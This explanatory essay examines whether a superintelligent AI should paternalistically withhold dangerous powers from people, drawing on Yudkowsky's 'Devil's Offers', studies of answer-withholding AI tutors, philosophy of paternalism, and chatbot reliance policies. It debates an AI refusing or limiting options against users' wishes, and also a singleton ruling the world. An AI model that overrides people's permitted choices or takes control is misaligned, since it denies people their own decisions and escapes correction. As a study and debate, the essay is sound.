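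At first the earring advises only on major decisions. Later it recommends what to have for breakfast, and eventually it uses a language of hisses and clicks to direct individual muscles, and the wearer obeys by reflex. She usually ends up rich and much loved, with a large and happy family. In the histories of 274 wearers, nobody regretted following its advice. But priests preparing the wearers' bodies for burial find that the neocortex, the part of the brain most associated with thought, has wasted away.

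The warning comes from a source that is never wrong, yet these wearers all ignore it. They might have paid more attention if the earring had explained what would happen to their brains. There may also be a selection effect, because anyone who took the earring off at once would have left little to record. The one visitor who investigates it thoroughly does take it off, and has it locked away. The story illustrates how a true warning can fail when everything that follows it is pleasant, but it doesn't suggest that warnings never work.

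Even a better warning might not have persuaded everyone. A reader called celandine13 asked why it should matter who is living such a successful life, so long as someone is. Scott replied by asking whether she would swallow a parasitic worm that ate her brain, took over her goals and then lived much the same life, only better.

The earring's danger also differs from Phaethon's. Its wearers make thousands of sensible decisions to follow good advice, with no single disastrous hour, and waiting a day before each decision would change nothing.

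### Doing one's own neuroscience

Yudkowsky proposes making dangerous powers hard to acquire. If people could not ask a Sophotech to edit their brains or buy a standard package at the supermarket, they would have to study neuroscience until they could make the changes themselves. He hopes that anyone able to do so would also be smart enough to decide against it.

The more dangerous the power, the more of the work people would have to do themselves. For a moderately dangerous power, they might have to build their own surgical equipment. For a very dangerous one, they would also have to do the underlying science, and Yudkowsky suggests that a singleton might be justified in prohibiting standard textbooks in some fields. People would then have to rule out their own bad hypotheses and fight their own overconfidence. They would also have the joy of making a major discovery, which textbooks would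 have spoiled. He compares this with gravity, which nobody calls a tyrant for keeping people on the ground. People can build spaceships if they work and study hard, but the world would be more dangerous if a six-year-old could build one in an hour from string and cardboard.

One commenter objected that being able to recreate a power from scratch is not a strong sign that a person will use it well. This seems right, since a brilliant neuroscientist can still be miserable, vain or reckless. Another commenter suggested that Yudkowsky chose a weak test on purpose, because people would no longer feel free if a Friendly AI blocked every bad choice. On this reading, the rule is a compromise between safety and freedom.

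The rule also works partly as a waiting period. A person in a rage will have calmed down long before she finishes learning neuroscience, even if the study makes her no wiser. The delay does much less to stop someone who wants the same foolish thing for twenty years.

Another objection was that someone might teach herself enough to alter her own brain but not enough to repair it, since repairing a change takes more knowledge than making one. Psy-Kosh pointed out that some people might need their intelligence boosted before they could master the science, so a rule against outside help could shut them out permanently.

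The most damaging objection came from a commenter called Cameron, who argued that banning textbooks would take away the instructions for doing the dangerous thing safely. People would have to learn by trial and error, without knowing about anyone else's disasters. Cameron asked whether they might at least see the casualty statistics for each prohibited field.

Yudkowsky conceded that this was "a fair enough comment". He explained that he was used to artificial intelligence, where naive people usually accomplish nothing and so don't get far enough to hurt themselves. But a beginner at brain editing can succeed in changing something and never get a second try. He still wanted a lock that people could open only once they knew how dangerous the power was. He thought that requiring them to build an AI without help on a 100 MHz computer with one gigabyte of memory would probably be strong enough.

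This version partly answers Cameron, because people could practise on something other than their own brains and read casualty statistics freely. But it weakens the original hope that people who learn to build a power also learn its dangers. Someone could be very good at programming an old computer and still know very little about what happens to a person who deletes her capacity for boredom.

### Tutors that withhold the answer

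Experiments with AI tutors test, on a small scale, whether withholding help can be better for people. The stakes are far lower than in the Golden Oecumene, because a pupil who learns too little about a topic can study it again.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand high school pupils different kinds of help while they practised mathematics. One group used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a second used a version that gave hints but not answers, and a control group had only textbooks and notes. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than the control group, and those with the hints-only version scored 127 per cent higher. Everyone then took an exam without help. Pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than the control group, while those who had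 used the hints-only version did about as well as the control group.

So withholding answers prevented most of the harm, but the pupils learned no more than they would have without AI. Dolan (2026) reports in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that pupils also misjudged their own learning. Those with the ordinary chatbot thought they had learned as much as their classmates, and those with the limited tutor thought they had done better. This fits Yudkowsky's premise that people are poor judges of their own weaknesses.

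However, the comparison between the two chatbots does not isolate the effect of withholding answers. The researchers had also given the limited tutor the correct solutions, while the ordinary chatbot was right only 51 per cent of the time. Some pupils may have done badly because they copied wrong answers.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by giving the assistant the correct answers. In an experiment with 585 adults, those who had practised fractions with the assistant later solved 71 per cent of problems without help, compared with 77 per cent for those who had practised without it. Assistant users who had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent. People chose how to use the assistant, so the gap between these last two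 groups may partly reflect differences between the people in them.

A chess experiment comes closer to a devil's offer, because its groups differed only in whether they had an extra option. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani recruited over 200 chess students for a twelve-week training programme. INSEAD Knowledge reports that everyone received AI tips at key moments, but one group could also ask for help at any time. That group improved by 30 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for the group without the option, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*.

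PYMNTS's *Wharton Study Finds Structured AI Improves Learning More Than On-Demand Help* reports that many of the learners knew frequent help might hold them back but asked for it anyway. When the researchers asked the students with on-demand help what they would prefer in future training, the most popular choice, at 40 per cent, was no tips at all (Glessmer, 2026). Like Gul and Pesendorfer's diner, the students who chose this preferred a menu without the temptation. Still, both groups learned more than students who had no access to the platform.

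Unrestricted help does not always do harm, either. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject and write an essay, and allowed about half of them to use any AI they liked. Those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Across 14 other studies, AI improved learning by an average of 0.19 standard deviations.

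Contractor and Reyes also compared six experiments that steered randomly chosen learners away from letting the AI do their work. Later test scores rose in four of the experiments. In another, a tutor designed to guide students step by step did no better than ordinary ChatGPT. In the last, written advice on using AI well led students to paste in fewer questions but did not improve their exam results.

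## Is withholding an offer paternalism?

Paternalism is, roughly, overriding or replacing a person's judgement for her own good. A machine that stopped people from using powers they already had would plainly be paternalistic. Philosophers disagree about whether it would also be paternalistic for a machine to keep quiet about a power it could have offered.

### Two definitions

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin proposes that a person acts paternalistically towards someone if she interferes with their liberty or autonomy, by doing or omitting something, without their consent and only because she thinks it will do them good.

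On this definition, silence can be paternalistic, but only if it interferes with something. Dworkin is unsure whether a father acts paternalistically if he thinks a daughter is bad with money and so leaves her share to another child, with instructions to use it for her benefit. She has no legal claim to the inheritance, so it is hard to see what liberty she has lost. Phaethon has no obvious claim on a Sophotech's surgical skills either, and a Sophotech that never mentioned them would be in much the same position as the father.

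But Dworkin does count withholding information as interference when a person has a right to it. If people have a right to know how their own brains work, hiding the location of the pleasure centres, or banning textbooks as Yudkowsky suggested, is paternalism even on Dworkin's definition.

Seana Shiffrin's definition is broader and doesn't require anyone to lose liberty. As Hausman (2018) explains in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, Shiffrin thinks someone acts paternalistically when she substitutes her own judgement or agency for another person's, in a matter that is properly the other person's business, because she thinks her own is better. In Hausman's version of one of Shiffrin's examples, Martha refuses to help Mary with a maths problem because she believes Mary would do better to work it out alone. Martha has acted paternalistically, even though Mary can still do everything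 she could do before. The refusal would not have been paternalistic if Martha had refused only because she was busy.

Yudkowsky distinguishes three ways of getting a dangerous power, and under both definitions, interfering with two of them is paternalism: stopping a mind from using an ability it has grown into, and forbidding a neuroscientist to sell brain surgery to willing customers. (Dworkin would call the ban on sales "impure" paternalism, because it restricts the seller to protect the buyer.) The definitions may differ on the third, an offer from a superintelligence. A superintelligence that withholds surgery for people's own good is doing what Martha does, so Shiffrin's definition covers it, but Dworkin's may not.

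In *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, Cholbi (2016) says that a paternalist who withholds information considers what the other person would choose if she had it, and keeps quiet to prevent that choice. He sees no moral difference between steering someone this way and steering her by doing something. This offers an answer to the objection that a person who has never heard of the surgery has made no judgement for the machine to replace.

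Yudkowsky could not have relied much on the difference. Ten days before "Devil's Offers", he had argued that someone with unlimited power is still responsible when they do nothing, because doing nothing is also a choice. He wrote that the only excuse left for not helping is that one shouldn't. So a superintelligence needs a good reason to withhold an offer, whether or not philosophers would call that paternalism.

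### Lapses, mistakes and values

Cholbi thinks that paternalism is always objectionable to some degree but that a large enough benefit can justify it. How large the benefit must be depends partly on what the paternalist interferes with. Dworkin's article describes some distinctions that help in judging this.

John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to walk across a damaged bridge, with no time to warn him. A soft paternalist would hold the man back only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, he may. This view supports making Phaethon wait until he is calm, but not keeping the surgery from him forever.

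A weak paternalist also stops people from using means that defeat their own ends. If Phaethon wants a long and heroic life but, in a fit of temper, is about to delete his judgement, a weak paternalist can stop him. But a woman who has wanted for thirty years to be unable to grieve, and who understands exactly what the edit would do, isn't mistaken about means. Only a strong paternalist, who thinks people can be wrong about what to want, would refuse her.

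Respect for autonomy can also support withholding an offer. Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up. Dworkin extends this argument to drugs that destroy the mind, and it fits the deletion of free will very well. The case for withholding is therefore strongest for the disasters Helion fears, and much weaker for edits that leave a person able to think and change her mind again.

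### The better judge

Yudkowsky's own defence is about trust. He returns to the acquaintance who is afraid of flying and suggests that a superintelligence might not help such a man by offering him the option of driving.

One commenter thought the comparison was unfair to careful drivers, because the accident statistics include people who are drunk, exhausted or racing. He estimated, without citing a source, that the risk would be about a tenth as high without them. A superintelligence could presumably work out the risk for this driver. The harder problem is that the driver may know the risk and still prefer it to several hours of terror, and a kind machine would have to take that fear into account.

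Yudkowsky expects people to dislike the idea of a paternalistic machine because they are used to human governments. He argues that officials are as foolish as everyone else, have less at stake than the people they govern, and tend to be corrupted by power. He thinks people are right to be wary of officials but likely to underestimate how far they could trust a superintelligence without these faults. Hausman similarly thinks a wise and well-meaning older sibling could make better decisions for almost everyone, but points out that governments are not staffed by such siblings.

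Yudkowsky then asks whether a person dealing with a superintelligence that cares about her really has a "superior epistemic vantage point", that is, whether she knows anything about her own good that it doesn't.

Yudkowsky sets a much stricter standard for human adults. In a comment under "Harmful Options", he wrote that they are very rarely justified in removing the choices of other adults who have not chosen to trust them. He made an exception for parents, because they know far more than their children, have natural motives to care for them, and belong to a species with long experience of parents restricting children's choices. Another commenter noted that this experience is a biased sample, since everyone looking back on it descends from children who survived. A benevolent superintelligence would have the knowledge and the motives, but nobody has any experience of living under one.

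The argument also assumes that the machine is benevolent. Yudkowsky warns against trusting every agent that claims to be trustworthy, especially one weak enough to need people's goodwill. A machine that could already do as it liked would have less reason to pretend to be benevolent. But while people are still deciding whether to build it or switch it on, its builders need those people's goodwill, and the machine may need it too. Yudkowsky gives people a good reason to defer to a superintelligence they already know is kind, but this reason does not help them find out whether their own machine is kind.

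Even then, Cholbi would not accept that better judgement settles the matter. He argues that respect for people as rational agents requires deferring to them even when they reason imperfectly. Mill similarly thought a man's own way of arranging his life is best because it is his own. A superintelligence could let people make many mistakes so that they can run their own lives. It is harder to see why it should let them make a mistake that would permanently end their ability to do so.

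### The shop that sells banned products

Yudkowsky had discussed paternalism by human governments in *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided* (2007). Robin Hanson had proposed shops allowed to sell banned products, and Yudkowsky replied that some poor, honest and not very educated mother of five would go into one, buy "Dr. Snakeoil's Sulfuric Acid Drink" for her arthritis, and die.

Yudkowsky meant this only as a prediction, though some people took it as an argument for regulation. He thought someone could accept that the woman would die without deserving it, weigh the costs and benefits, and still keep the shops open. He criticised libertarians who deny the cost by saying that anyone who ignores a clear warning label deserves what happens. He was equally critical of people who deny the cost of regulation by assuming that regulators can learn to choose rationally.

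"Devil's Offers" is consistent with this. Phaethon, too, would not deserve to suffer for a foolish choice, and his father's warning does not make the harm his own fault. But the regulator is different. Closing the shops carries the risk that officials will abuse their power, and Yudkowsky assumes that a benevolent superintelligence would not. The same calculation can therefore favour allowing the shops when humans regulate them and withholding offers when a superintelligence does. Even in 2007 he treated death as a special case, because the dead cannot learn from their mistakes. The same is true of someone who has deleted her ability to learn.

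### "A God to rule us all"

In a comment on "Devil's Offers", Hanson asked why Yudkowsky was trying to guess what a Friendly AI would choose. He argued that the guesses make no difference if anyone who disagrees with the AI will just be told that it is smarter and more moral than they are. But if the guesses will influence its design, everyone else has reason to worry about how good Yudkowsky's intuitions are.

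Yudkowsky answered that some readers were tempted to summarise his plan as "creating a God to rule us all", and that concrete guesses had held people's attention better than his abstract explanations. He considered such a god an example of asking too little of the future. One reader replied that the post strengthened that impression of his plan.

This explains why Yudkowsky was writing about the subject, but he answers the worry about his intuitions in *What I Think, If Not Why*, from earlier the same month. There he insists that programmers must not put their personal values, including his own, into a Friendly AI. His guesses would then be forecasts, not instructions. They still have some use, because people deciding whether to support such a project will want to know what life might be like afterwards.

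Yudkowsky himself wanted very little rule by anyone. He called himself strongly individualistic and said his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf. He imagined a superintelligence that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background, and vanish once nobody needed it.

Hanson was not reassured. He wrote that many people would see an attempt to build an AI that takes over the world as an act of war against them, however fair the process. Yudkowsky compared himself to someone who divides a pie into equal shares when he could have seized all of it. He is right that this is much better than seizing it, but Hanson's point was that the others had not agreed to let Yudkowsky divide it.

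### Blocking only the horrors

About three years later, another commenter proposed withholding much less. The machine would refuse to help only if the consequences would predictably horrify the people affected, such as being tortured forever, being completely destroyed, or losing their sense of boredom. Losing all their money or alienating all their friends would not count. People who wanted more protection could ask the machine to remove other options from their surroundings, and people who wanted to destroy themselves would have to do it without its help.

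This would suit Gul and Pesendorfer's diner, who would be glad to have the hamburger off the menu. It would do less for Phaethon, whose pride would stop him from asking. If people could cancel the extra limits at any moment, the temptation would be only one request further away, but if they could not, the limits would be much like a Werewolf Contract.

Someone in the thread asked what the horrifying cases have in common, and whether choosing to be without friends forever would be horrifying enough to count. The proposal's author had no general test. One possible rule is to allow only choices that a person could later reverse, which would permit bankruptcy and forbid deleting boredom. But this rule would also forbid some things that people may reasonably want, such as a painless death after ten thousand years.

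Another commenter wondered why parents with such powerful technology would keep creating children who make bad choices. He could understand not forcibly "fixing" people who already exist, but giving a new person better judgement from the start wouldn't override her wishes. This is a strong objection to treating human weakness as fixed in the far future. But whoever decides what counts as good judgement would be shaping a whole character, which is a much greater power than deciding what to offer. Yudkowsky says he usually thinks about changing environments before changing people, and prefers to change people slowly.

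### A kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom explains why people might object even to a superintelligence that treated them well. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her life at will, even if they never do, a condition he calls domination. For example, a slave is dominated even if her kindly master lets her live as she pleases for years.

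Pettit accepts some restrictions. In one of his examples, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells her to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice. When she refuses to hand it over at once, she does not dominate him, because he remains in control of the arrangement. By this standard, limits that people choose for themselves would be acceptable, but limits that a singleton imposed and nobody could ever overrule would not be, even if they were wise.

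Coherent extrapolated volition is only a partial answer, because the machine would work out humanity's idealised wishes and people might have no way to correct its conclusions. Yudkowsky might still reply that some domination is unavoidable, since without a singleton people could be at the mercy of several superintelligences, not all of them benevolent.

### Gravity and the missing $250

Yudkowsky's comparison with gravity does not answer Pettit's objection, because a superintelligence that withheld a power could always have decided otherwise. Gravity has no will, so it cannot restrict people for their own good or make an exception when someone asks.

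In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky tries to describe a superintelligence that is more like gravity. He begins with the legal principle that judges should follow earlier decisions. The usual reason for it is predictability, since people can make plans and contracts if they know how the courts will rule. On this view, the law only has to make the world predictable enough for people to improve their own futures, even if the world isn't perfect.

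He then imagines an AI whose goal is for a man to make at least $1,000,000. It forecasts that he will earn $999,750 by himself, so it gives him $250 and leaves. On one view, he made 99.975 per cent of the money. On another, his work made no difference, because if he had been someone who would earn nothing, the AI would have forecast this and given him the whole million.

The disagreement is easier to see as a formula. If the man would earn *e* by himself, the AI's policy leaves him with

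max(*e*, $1,000,000).

Below a million, this is the same whatever he does. Suppose instead that the AI gives everybody $1,000,000 regardless of what they will earn. He then ends up with

$1,000,000 + *e*,

and every dollar he earns is a dollar more. The larger gift is four thousand times the size of the smaller one, but Yudkowsky's second view is that it interferes less with the man's life. A commenter suggested a simpler way to put this: what matters is what the AI would have done if he had worked more or less hard.

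The same reasoning applies to dangerous powers. A superintelligence could study each person and withhold exactly the powers that she would misuse. Nobody would ever ruin herself, but her own good sense would play no part in that. Under a general rule, such as one that lets people edit their brains once they have worked out the neuroscience, whether she ruins herself still depends partly on her own judgment. This is a reason for Yudkowsky to prefer the general rule, even though withholding powers person by person would be safer.

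*Free to Optimize* therefore recommends a world with improved rules that are stable and simple enough for people to understand and use. People do not pray to gravity to spare their aeroplanes, because they know it does not adapt to individuals. If a superintelligence behaved the same way, people would have no reason to spend their lives pleading with it.

General rules restrict even people who don't need protection. If nine people in ten would be safe with a power, a rule that protects the tenth makes the other nine go without it or work for years to get it. One commenter also doubted that the rules could be simple. Even a short rule like "Do not let people harm themselves irreversibly" takes judgement to apply, so the rules might need an intelligence behind them after all. Someone replied that judges reason in complicated ways too, and people can predict them because both reason similarly.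 But they conceded that beings smarter than humans would be harder to predict.

Stable rules would also only partly answer Pettit's objection. They would protect people from a machine's changing preferences, but a machine that can rewrite the rules and chooses not to is still a kindly master. To meet the objection fully, it would have to lose that ability, perhaps by vanishing, as Yudkowsky had imagined. Nobody would then be there to stop a less scrupulous superintelligence from making offers.

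### Chatbots and reliance

Companies that make chatbots already face a much milder version of this problem. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them not to encourage engagement or reliance that is against a person's real interests, but it accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who wants a working program may not want to learn to write one. If a legal activity is dangerous only to the person asking, Claude should generally lean towards respecting her autonomy. In the late 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to tell a user when a request seems to conflict with her broader goals, and then to accept her decision unless a higher-ranking rule forbids it. They should also avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. Both companies give considerable weight to what users decide, but Anthropic's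 test for reliance is closer to Yudkowsky's 2004 idea of what people would want if they thought better.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for exchanges that could leave people with false beliefs, with moral judgements that were not really their own, or acting against their own values. Severe examples of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it at once, with typical comments such as "It wasn't me."

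In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more approval than average. Because the data are separate, they do not show that the people who approved were the ones who later felt regret. Sharma and colleagues suggest that immediate ratings may be a poor guide to people's long-term interests, but also that some people may really want to defer.

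These cases are very different from Phaethon's. A message that damages a relationship can do lasting harm, but it leaves the sender's judgement intact, so she can still regret sending it. If Claude refused to write it, she could ask another chatbot or write it herself. An assistant that knows little about her beyond what she has typed doesn't understand her life better than she does, so Yudkowsky's argument from trust gives it very little reason to overrule her.
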